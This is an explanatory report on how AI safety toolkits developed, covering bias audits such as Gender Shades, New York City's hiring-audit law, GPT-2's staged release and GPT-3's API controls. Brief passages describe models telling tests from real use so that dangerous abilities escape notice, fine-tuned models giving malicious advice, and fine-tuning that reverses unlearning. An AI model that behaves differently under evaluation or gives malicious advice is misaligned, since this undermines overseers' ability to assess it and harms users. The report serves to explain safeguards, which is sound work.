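# How AI safety toolkits changed, from data checks and access controls to watermarking, red-teaming and continuous monitoring

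## What a safety toolkit is and which risks it is meant to reduce

An AI safety toolkit is the set of practical measures, or safeguards, that a developer uses to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Before generative AI (AI that produces text or images) came into wide use, the toolkit consisted mainly of data checks, bias reviews and limits on who could use a system. Developers later added red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), watermarking (hidden marks in AI-generated content) and continuous monitoring of systems in use. Most of these measures are still voluntary, but laws have begun to cover some of them. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment for governments with contributions from more than a hundred experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point to new rules in the European Union, South Korea and California, and consider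 it too early to judge their effect.

### Systems that sort and systems that produce

A predictive system takes an input, such as a loan application or a photograph of a face, and sorts or scores it. It returns one answer from a small range that its designers chose beforehand, such as approve or refuse, match or no match, or a number from 0 to 100. A tester can therefore run the system on examples with known answers and count the errors. Most of the harm comes from wrong answers and what people do with them, as when a bank turns down a creditworthy borrower or the police question the wrong person.

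A generative system produces new text, images or audio. It can also take actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, when a developer connects it to other software. The language model behind a chatbot also works by prediction. It estimates which word or word fragment is likely to come next, adds one, and starts again with the longer text. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to the risks of generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attributes a typical fault, confidently stated falsehoods, to this procedure. The output follows the statistics of the training data, which can produce a true sentence or an equally confident false one.

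The range of possible harm grew for several reasons besides false statements. An essay has no single right answer, so counting errors is no longer enough to judge whether a system is safe. A model with broad knowledge can help a chemistry student, but it can also help someone who wants to poison people, whereas a loan-scoring model is of little use for either purpose. Outputs also spread, so a fake photograph can deceive people who have never used the system that made it. A system that takes actions can do damage before anyone reads its output.

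Security specialists have had to extend their lists of attacks accordingly. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks published in March 2025, lists evasion (altering an input so the system misreads it), poisoning (tampering with the training data) and privacy attacks (extracting information about that data) for predictive systems. For generative systems, it lists all of these and misuse. A summary of the catalogue by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the system will read, and the security of AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision.

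Older problems, such as harmful bias, persist in generative AI. NIST lists bias among twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens. Image generators, for example, showed too few women and members of racial minorities when users asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors or judges.

### The life of a model and the place of each tool

Bengio and colleagues divide a model's life into six stages, from collecting data to updating the finished product. The stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry them out. A simpler division into data collection, training, testing, release and use is enough to show where each tool applies.

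During data collection, developers gather text, images or records, clean them and format them for a model to learn from. A data check means inspecting, documenting, filtering or reweighting this material. The largest models learn from more examples from across the internet than people could read, so developers filter most of them with software, which makes mistakes. Whether a text is harmful can also depend on who reads it. A virology paper may help a vaccine researcher or somebody planning an attack.

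In the next stage, training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input, until the model does better on its examples. The first round, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to suit it to a particular purpose or make it refuse certain requests. None of the six tools is used only during training, but this is when developers act on much of what they learn from the other tools. For instance, when testers find an input that gets a forbidden answer, developers can train the model to refuse it.

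Bias reviews and red-teaming belong mainly to testing. A bias review measures whether a system performs worse for some groups of people or treats them differently. It compares rates between groups, so it needs a fair sample of each. In red-teaming, people or programs look for the worst case by deliberately trying to make a system behave badly. A single successful input is a result, but a red team that finds nothing has learned much less, since another team might have succeeded. Bengio and colleagues add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability can escape notice before release.

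At release, the developer decides how much access to give others. Access control means rules and technical limits on who may use a model, for what and how much. The options range from fully closed to fully open. Google kept its Flamingo model internal. Midjourney offers its image generator only through its own application. Other developers provide an API, an interface that lets customers' programs use a model that stays on the developer's computers, and some also let customers fine-tune the model through it. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. A few developers also publish the training data and code.

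The biggest step in releasing a model is making its weights open, because the developer can then no longer recall copies, see what people do with them or make anyone install a fix. Before that, it can close an account or fix a fault for every user at once.

Continuous monitoring means watching a system's inputs, outputs, users or actions for as long as it is in use. The second update to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists five places to watch: the hardware, incoming requests, the model's internal computations, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer, and the answers themselves. A developer who finds something suspicious can record it, block the answer, alert a person or shut the system down.

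A watermark is a hidden statistical or visual pattern that lets a detector recognise AI-generated content. It may be a slight preference for certain words in text, a faint pattern across the pixels of an image, or a small change to the sound wave of a recording. The system inserts the pattern as it generates the content, so that people who come across it later can check where it came from. Provenance metadata serves the same purpose. It is signed information attached to a file that records where the file came from and how people edited it. Watermarks and provenance metadata can both be removed or forged.

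Bengio and colleagues also group safeguards by stage, but into three groups. The first makes the model safer during development and includes data filtering and training against known attacks. The second operates while a system is running and includes monitoring users, filtering requests and answers, requiring human approval of decisions, and sandboxing, which restricts what an AI agent can access. The third helps outsiders track models and their output in the world and includes watermarks and metadata.

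Bias reviews, access controls and red-teaming have no entry of their own in this scheme. Bias reviews are missing because the 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most capable systems and leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. A separate chapter on open-weight models covers access. Red-teaming is probably missing because it finds faults but doesn't stop anything by itself. The scheme is therefore useful for seeing where a safeguard acts, but it is a poor inventory of what developers do. The 2026 edition's argument for defence in depth, which means using several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses, rests on the same division into stages.

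### Counting what a filter catches

Several of these tools depend on a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories such as allowed and not allowed. Suppose a company's chatbot receives 10,000 requests in a day, and 100 of them ask for something the company forbids. A classifier checks each request before the chatbot answers. It stops 90 of the 100 forbidden requests and, by mistake, 198 of the 9,900 allowed ones. Its recall, the share of forbidden requests it stops, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of allowed requests it stops, is 2%.

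Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 requests, 100 of which are bad. If it catches 90 of the bad requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it stops 288 requests, more than two thirds of them harmless. Harmless requests are so much more common that flagging even a small share of them can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If a stricter classifier caught 99 of the bad requests but flagged 10% of the rest, it would stop 1,089 requests, 990 of them harmless. Recall, the share of bad requests caught, is therefore not enough to judge whether a filter is practical for a company to use.

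If the company publishes the model's weights, a user can run the model on a rented computer, where no request passes through the company's classifier. The classifier's recall for that user is effectively zero. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, and fine-tuning can undo it. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed "unlearning", which refers to techniques for suppressing dangerous knowledge in a trained model.

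### Five kinds of risk

Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (effects on society at large, such as changes in the labour market). Tools applied to a single model can do little about systemic risks. The other two categories are too broad for comparing tools, because a measure that prevents one malfunction may be useless against another. A finer division has five categories: unfair or faulty results, leakage of training data, misuse, deception by synthetic content, and misalignment.

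Unfair or faulty results are the oldest concern. British police forces use facial recognition to compare images from sources such as CCTV and phones with a national database. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. In 10,000 searches that should find no match, those rates would mean 4 wrong results for white subjects and 550 for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. The testers found the disparity only "in a limited set of circumstances", so the rates do not apply to all of the roughly 25,000 searches that police run each month. A result can also be faulty without being unfair to any group, as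 when a chatbot invents a detail in a summary of a patient's records and a doctor relies on it.

Leakage occurs when a model outputs material from its training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes experiments in which commercial models reproduced long passages of books almost word for word and, in select cases with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, full books. Companies do not disclose exactly what their models were trained on, so the experimenters mostly chose books that an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorised heavily. The results show what a determined person can extract from promising targets, but they do not measure how often ordinary users see such text. NIST warns that memorisation of personal information may also endanger privacy, even when the information appears in only a few training examples.

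Misuse is harm that a user intends. Some of it is well documented. Bengio and colleagues reported in the 2025 update that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Other protections are precautions against misuse that nobody has yet seen. That year, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help somebody make a biological weapon.

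Deception by synthetic content means that people take AI-generated material for something it is not. In May 2023, a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon went viral and briefly pushed down the stock market. Deliberately making such an image is a misuse of the system, so this risk overlaps with misuse. It deserves separate treatment because the people deceived are usually not customers of the company whose system made the image, and closing the creator's account does not help anyone already looking at it.

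Misalignment is harm from a model pursuing aims its developers did not want, with no ill intent on the user's part. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. This shows that unwanted behaviour can spread beyond what a model was taught. Because the researchers trained the models on bad examples, it does not show how often such behaviour arises without that training. NIST's 2024 guide does not include misalignment among its twelve risks. It covers only risks for which there was evidence at the time and leaves out speculative ones from more advanced systems.

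This report asks whether the tools used from 2018 to 2026 address different risks, and whether later tools replaced earlier ones. Some tools clearly address different risks. Even a perfect watermark, for example, would not change the error rates of police facial recognition. Other cases are less clear, because a single filter on training data might affect bias, leakage and misuse. If later tools replaced earlier ones, developers should have dropped data checks or access limits once they had red teams and monitors, rather than adding the new tools to the old. Developers may also have kept an old tool but used it for a new purpose, which a list of tool names would not show.

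## The Gender Shades audit and the first data and bias checks, 2018–2019

In 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii sold software that labelled a face in a photograph as male or female. None of them documented how their software performed on existing tests, so customers had little way of knowing whom it worked for. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) worked this out independently in *Gender Shades*. They first checked the data by counting who appeared in two existing collections of test photographs, then reviewed the software for bias by comparing its error rates for four groups of people.

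### Checking the photographs, then the software

The US government had designed the first collection, IJB-A, which contained 500 public figures, to be geographically diverse. The second, Adience, had 2,194 people whose photographs were clear enough to label. One of the researchers gave each person a skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest) and is used by dermatologists to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and the rest as darker. They preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and each includes people who look very different.

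Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Only 22 people in IJB-A, or 4.4%, were darker-skinned women. A system could misclassify all 22 and still classify more than 95% of the people in IJB-A correctly.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They picked these countries because women held a large share of the seats and most people there have either fairly dark or fairly light skin. A dermatologist decided the final skin types. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new collection, compared with 30.3% for lighter-skinned men, the largest group.

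In April and May 2017, Gender Shades tested the three companies' APIs, including Megvii's Face++, on the portraits. The error rate is the share of a group that the software put in the wrong category.

| System | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
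| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

All three systems did worst on darker-skinned women. IBM's misclassified 20.3% of all women and 22.4% of all darker-skinned people, but 34.7% of darker-skinned women, so separate tables for sex and skin type would have understated the problem.

A system's average error rate depends on who is in the test as well as on the software. If Microsoft's system classified 1,000 people in the same proportions as the parliamentary portraits, it would get 44 of the 213 darker-skinned women wrong, 15 of the 250 darker-skinned men, 4 of the 233 lighter-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men, for a total of 63 errors, or 6.3%. In IJB-A's proportions, the 1,000 people would include only 44 darker-skinned women, along with 160 darker-skinned men, 202 lighter-skinned women and 594 lighter-skinned men. If each group's error rate stayed the same, the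 system would make about 9, 10, 3 and 0 errors in those groups, or 2.2% overall. The average error rate would be about two thirds lower, even though the software would still get one in five darker-skinned women wrong.

Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether photo quality explained the gap, since portraits from the European parliaments tended to be sharper and more uniform than those from the African ones. They looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of good and consistent quality and the members had a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, with Microsoft's system misclassifying 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. This is good evidence that photo quality doesn't explain the whole gap, although the South African portraits included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, too few to estimate their error rate precisely.

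The audit could not identify the cause, and the companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in that data. They also expected higher error rates on everyday photographs, since the audit used official portraits, which are well lit and show people facing the camera.

### The same test a year later

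Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the first study had not named (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). Microsoft, IBM and Megvii had all released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates fell by 5.72 to 8.3 points. Amazon's software misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%.

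Among the named companies, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell to about 1.5% and Megvii's to about 4%, but IBM's was still about 17%, not far below that of Kairos. IBM reported 3.46% on a similar set of portraits, but it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. A customer who acts on every answer should expect an error rate closer to 17%.

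The audit plausibly caused much of the improvement. The largest gains came for the group it had singled out, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they announced their updates. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have been improving too. The comparison also involves only five companies, which differed in other ways besides whether the study had named them.

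Even if the audit was the cause, publicity may not have mattered most. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results in December 2017, about two months before publication. IBM had a new version ready when Buolamwini presented the paper in February, so it must have started work before most of the press coverage. A private warning may have been enough, or IBM may have acted because it knew that publication was coming. The follow-up cannot distinguish between these explanations.

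Better scores on this test also did not make facial analysis fair in general. Labelling a face as male or female is a different task from deciding whether two photographs show the same person. When NIST tested 189 algorithms on the second task in 2019, false positive rates for African American and Asian faces were often 10 to 100 times those for white faces. The disparities in British police searches also arise in matching faces.

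### Datasheets, model cards and fairness software

If developers published these error rates, a buyer would not need an outside audit to learn them. In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer a fixed list of questions about why they collected the data, who or what is in it, how they obtained and labelled it, and which uses they advise against. A datasheet for IJB-A could have stated that 4.4% of the people in the dataset were darker-skinned women.

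A datasheet also records whether the people in the data agreed to its use. This matters because the obvious way to fix an unbalanced face dataset is to gather more faces. IBM later built a more varied dataset from photos on Flickr, whose users had no chance to consent to having their photos used in facial recognition research.

In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru and Raji, proposed a similar document for finished models, called a model card. It gives a model's intended uses, the data used to test it and its results for different groups. For the three gender classifiers, the results by group would have looked much like the table above. Both documents depend on the developer to fill them in honestly, and neither corrects an error by itself.

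Software could automate some of the checking. Google's TensorFlow Data Validation, released in 2018, calculates summary statistics for a dataset and compares them with a schema, a description of what each column should contain. If ages arrive in months instead of years, or a column is empty, the program alerts users before they train a model on the data. Such tools are good at finding broken data, but an unbalanced dataset can pass every check. IJB-A would raise no alert unless somebody had labelled skin types and written a rule about their proportions. Filtering can even create an imbalance, as OpenAI found with its image generator DALL·E 2.

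IBM, whose classifier had made the most errors in the audit, released a free toolkit called AI Fairness 360 in September 2018. It contains dozens of measures of bias and several methods for reducing it, which change the training data, the training process or the finished model's answers.

One of the methods, reweighing, is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a company wants to train a hiring model on 100 past applicants, half of them women. It hired 30 of the men and 10 of the women. If hiring had been unrelated to sex, the 40 people hired would have been 20 men and 20 women. Reweighing therefore gives each hired woman a weight of 20/10, or 2, so she counts twice in training, and each hired man a weight of 20/30, or about 0.67. By the same method, each rejected woman gets a weight of 30/40, or 0.75, and each rejected man a weight of 30/20, or 1.5. In the weighted data, the hiring rate is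 40% for both sexes.

The software cannot determine whether this correction is right. The weights remove an old injustice from the data if the women were as well qualified as the men, but they may hide a real difference if the two groups had applied for different jobs. The available measures can also give conflicting results. Suppose that 90% of one group of borrowers and 80% of another would repay a loan. A system that predicts every case correctly has an error rate of zero for both groups, but it fails a test that requires equal approval rates. Somebody has to choose between the measures based on what the system is for.

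### What the toolkits leave to their users

*Gender Shades* came from outside the companies it examined, whereas most toolkits are for a company's own technical staff. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) studied 27 AI ethics toolkits, including AI software, checklists, worksheets and model cards. Technology companies helped produce 16 of them. Its main criticism is that the toolkits describe fairness as a social problem but offer mostly technical work for individual engineers and data scientists.

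Many of the toolkits include advice to consult the people a system might harm, but few have guidance on how to find these people or what to do if they object. One contains a recommendation for engagement that is "people-centered, partnerships-driven, and power-aware" but no explanation of how a team would achieve this. The toolkits also tend to be written as if whoever finds a problem can fix it. But an engineer who finds a high error rate for one group may have a manager who wants to release the product next week, and a toolkit that only calculates the error rate is little help in that dispute.

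The study's criticism of what the toolkits contain is convincing. It is weaker evidence of how they work in practice, because the researchers analysed the toolkits' text and documentation but did not observe teams using them. The researchers also chose the 27 toolkits for variety from 57 candidates, so the sample does not show how common each fault is among all toolkits.

The more modest tools are arguably useful because a standard record makes gaps visible. If a model card has a row for darker-skinned women and the developer leaves it blank, a buyer can ask why, and an engineer has something definite to show a manager. However, the record does not give either of them the power to insist on an answer. New York City has since tested a stronger version by legally requiring employers to publish such records.

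### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and tell applicants about the tool. The audits cover only sex and race or ethnicity.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. For tools that score people without selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer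 can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

Few employers seem to have published audits or notices to applicants in the first months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these documents from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated tools, and others may use them in ways the law does not cover. It requires an audit only if an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey said it did not apply to them. The share of employers that violate the law is therefore unknown.

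Published audits are probably more favourable than unpublished ones. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the first set were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. An employer has a good reason to withhold a low ratio, because publishing it could help somebody sue for discrimination.

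Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits from the period up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. Because each audit contains many ratios, a large share of audits can include a low one even when only a small share of all ratios are low.

Their work also supports the case for standard records. The law requires auditors to report how many applicants they left out because their sex or race was unknown, and 83% of the audits had such gaps. Because the number is public, outsiders can calculate how much the missing data might change the results. In the earlier example, the tool advanced 40 of 100 women and half of the men. If 50 more applicants did not state their sex, and all 50 were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or about 0.27. If all 50 were women the tool advanced, the rate would be 90/150, or 0.6. With the men's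 rate still at 0.5, the women's impact ratio could range from 0.53 to 1.2.

Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This figure assumes that everybody with missing data belongs to one group, which they acknowledge is extreme. It fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the rest. Under both assumptions, many reassuring results are less certain than they look.

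Other faults are harder to see from the published numbers. An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, even if little or none of the data comes from the employer's own hiring. Some audits used invented test data, which cannot show how a tool treats real applicants. In at least one case, a program had generated the applicants' scores at random.

Enforcement has been weak. In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, head of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She reported few complaints and promised an "education-first approach". A low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance, because applicants usually can't tell whether the law covers the tool that assessed them.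 In an audit published that December, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department has since changed its approach. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients from November, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff and an early interest in algorithmic decisions. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More employers may publish audits as a result, but the available counts all predate the change.

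### Measuring bias in free text

Local Law 144 applies to tools that produce a simplified output, such as a score, a tag or a ranking. A recruiter who asks a chatbot for a written paragraph about each applicant gets none of these, so the law may not apply. An auditor would also have no selection rate to calculate an impact ratio from.

Researchers get around the lack of a number in two main ways. One is to make the model choose from fixed answers, as in the Bias Benchmark for QA, which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. A typical item describes a grandfather and a grandson trying to book a taxi by phone, then asks which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The story doesn't say, so the correct answer is that there is not enough information. If a model keeps choosing the grandfather, it is probably relying on a stereotype. A second version of the story includes the answer, to test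 whether the model ignores evidence that contradicts the stereotype. The benchmark is easy to repeat, and Anthropic was still using it for new Claude models in 2025. However, a model may learn to answer such questions cautiously and still write worse references for one group than for another.

The alternative is to let the model write freely and change one detail of the request. A tester might ask for 1,000 reference letters for a man and 1,000 for a woman with the same career, then count how many mention leadership. If 620 of the men's letters and 540 of the women's mention it, the ratio is 0.87. That would pass the four-fifths rule, but the rule was meant for hiring decisions, and nobody has established how large a difference in wording is harmful. The result also depends on what the tester counts. Counting mentions would miss a difference if the women's letters mentioned leadership just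 as often but described it less warmly.

Testers can look for less obvious differences by having people read the answers, but this is slow, so they increasingly use another language model. In 2024, OpenAI used one to check whether ChatGPT treated users differently based on their names. The model's judgements agreed with those of human raters more closely on gender stereotypes than on racial and ethnic ones.

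## GPT-2 and GPT-3 and control over who gets access, 2019–2022

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, had no single use for a bias review to start from, unlike a system for choosing job applicants or matching faces. It could complete a news report, a product review or a phishing email from the opening lines. OpenAI therefore tried to reduce misuse by controlling who got the model and when. It published GPT-2 in four steps over nine months. It did not publish the weights of its successor, GPT-3, and let customers use it only through an API.

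### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. On topics common in that text, such as Brexit, the model wrote a reasonable passage about half the time. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. People could already do all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that a model would make it much cheaper.

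GPT-2 came in four sizes, measured in parameters, or weights, and the larger versions wrote more coherently. OpenAI published the smallest, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019. It withheld the larger ones along with the training data and code. OpenAI knew some other groups could build a copy, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give AI researchers time to discuss the consequences.

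In May 2019, OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters and called its plan "staged release." It also began sharing the two largest versions privately with outside researchers. In judging the May version safe enough to release, OpenAI considered, among other things, how easily people could get coherent text from it and how soon others were likely to build something similar, which it believed many groups could already do.

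The version with 774 million parameters followed in August, together with the partners' first results. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University had shown people news articles written with GPT-2, and 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects a person and a model working together. OpenAI released this version even though it wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

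OpenAI published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then the Cornell researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI gave the small gain between the last two as a reason to release the full model.

Comparing each version with the one before makes sense, because a propagandist could already download the August version. But a developer that makes only this comparison can approve a series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one. Credibility was also an incomplete measure of the danger. A larger model's best text might be no more convincing, but its output might need less sorting by hand, which would matter to someone sending thousands of messages. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as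 outputs became more reliable.

OpenAI had also built a classifier that detected about 95% of the full model's output. It had estimated in August that a detector in real use would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. A website that receives a million human-written posts a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them if its detector misclassified 5% of human writing, but only 1,000 if it misclassified 0.1%. OpenAI's research also suggested that fine-tuning a language model made its output harder to detect, and larger models were harder to detect than smaller ones.

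Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies confirmed that GPT-2 could be misused when they fine-tuned it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing. This was weak reassurance, because anybody who had downloaded GPT-2 could run it in private, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

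### The dispute over withholding GPT-2

The first announcement drew criticism within days. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, called the approach counterproductive. According to VentureBeat, Anandkumar argued that secrecy hurts students and academics with the fewest resources and does little to stop malicious groups from building their own copy. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI answered that they were not confident people would use the model more for good than for harm.

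Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) made a broader case for release. Zhang separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Governments have to restrict access to nuclear weapons because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but people who know about photo editing are protected because they stop trusting every photograph. Stalin could erase his enemies from pictures when few people knew this was possible, whereas today almost everyone has heard of Photoshop. Zhang therefore argued that the best defence against GPT-2 was to let everyone see what it could do. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

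The comparison works better for a single sensational fake than for large numbers of fakes. Readers who know that a program can write product reviews may be unable to tell which of 200 reviews are genuine, and if they distrust all of them, they hurt the honest reviewers too. Zhang's argument about research is harder to answer. Scientists check a surprising result by running the model themselves, and they make progress by building on each other's models. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, disputed the general assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

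Anandkumar was at least partly right about copying. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and later that month two recent Brown University graduates published a replica of the full-size model. But Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed OpenAI's example and held back large models of their own. The delay gave OpenAI's partners several months for research they could not have done before a February release, but it didn't keep the technology scarce for long.

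Nobody knows whether releasing GPT-2 gradually prevented any harm. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later came to see the episode as an example of "outsized caution". Brundage, who had left the company by then, objected that the gradual release was already an example of the step-by-step approach OpenAI now recommends, and accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). The lack of known harm cannot settle this, because one would expect it both if GPT-2 was never very dangerous and if the precautions worked.

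### Why an API gives a developer more control

After November 2019, OpenAI could not take GPT-2 back. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) explains why withholding parts of a model is a poor way to control its use. A trained model is a file that people can copy, alter and pass on, but it is also a tool. By releasing or withholding an essential part of the file, a developer can only allow every use of the tool or none.

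Shevlane gives Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT as an example of an imprecise restriction. Its developers worried about offensive answers, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the complete chatbot, including its offensive answers. Releasing smaller versions of GPT-2 was similarly imprecise, because they were worse at everything, not just at writing fake news.

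An API separates the tool from the file, because customers receive only the model's answers. This gives the developer four powers that it loses when it publishes the weights:

- It can refuse a customer, a particular use or a single request.
- It can limit how much text a customer generates and how fast.
- It can log requests and answers, and look through them for signs of misuse.
- It can withdraw access, or remove an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

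Suppose a company gets permission to build a mathematics tutor on GPT-3. To keep the tutor on topic, Shevlane explains, the company's program might place each pupil's question below a few examples in which the model answers questions about mathematics and declines one about politics. GPT-3 tends to continue the pattern. If the company later changes the examples and starts producing political posts, the API's operator can see the new requests and close the account. The company would then lose access to the model, because it has no copy of its own. If it had built the tutor on its own copy of GPT-2, OpenAI would probably never have known about the change.

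The separation is imperfect because a customer can collect many answers and train another model to imitate them, although usage limits slow this down. The developer also has to monitor what customers do, which creates a privacy problem that publishing the weights does not.

OpenAI (2020) said it chose an API partly for safety, but also to earn revenue and because smaller companies could not afford to run such a large model themselves. An API lets a company charge users as well as block spammers, so the choice is weak evidence of how much OpenAI was willing to give up for safety.

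### The controls on GPT-3

OpenAI opened the API in June 2020 as a private beta, a trial limited to approved customers, including the forum Reddit, the study-aid company Quizlet and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. Everyone else joined a waiting list. Having a small group of known users limits the damage from an unexpected problem and makes it easier to trace who caused it.

Approved customers could experiment, but they needed a further review before putting an application into use. OpenAI asked who the end users were, how the customer planned to deal with misuse, and how open-ended the application was. It considered programs that generated any text a user wanted to be much riskier than those with a narrow task. It generally allowed keyword extraction, prohibited spam, and decided case by case on uses such as writing social media posts.

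According to Packt's *Going live*, a chapter of a guide for programmers, an application counted as live and needed review once it served more than five people, even if they were all colleagues. If a customer skipped the review, OpenAI could without warning revoke their key, the code that gives a program access to the API.

Reviewers assessed the design of an application, but they could not read everything it later produced, so OpenAI also needed automatic limits. By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, and the API generated an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Reading that much would take 37,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

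One control was the token quota, which capped the total number of tokens (words or fragments of words) an account could process. Another was the rate limit, which capped how much a customer could request in a given time, such as a minute or a day. Suppose a spammer's messages are 500 tokens long. A quota of 1 million tokens a month would stop the spammer after at most 2,000 messages. A limit of 60 requests a minute, with no quota, would allow 86,400 messages a day, though it would still prevent a sudden flood and give the developer some time to notice.

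Neither limit depends on what the text says, so OpenAI also offered its customers a free content filter, a classifier they could use to catch harmful output. OpenAI covered the filter's weaknesses with broader rules. OpenAI (2021) banned adult content altogether because its system could not reliably tell harmful cases from acceptable ones. It also prohibited hate, harassment, malware, deception, spam and political campaigning, among other things. A blanket ban is easier to enforce than a fine distinction, but it turns away legitimate users, such as a novelist writing a sex scene.

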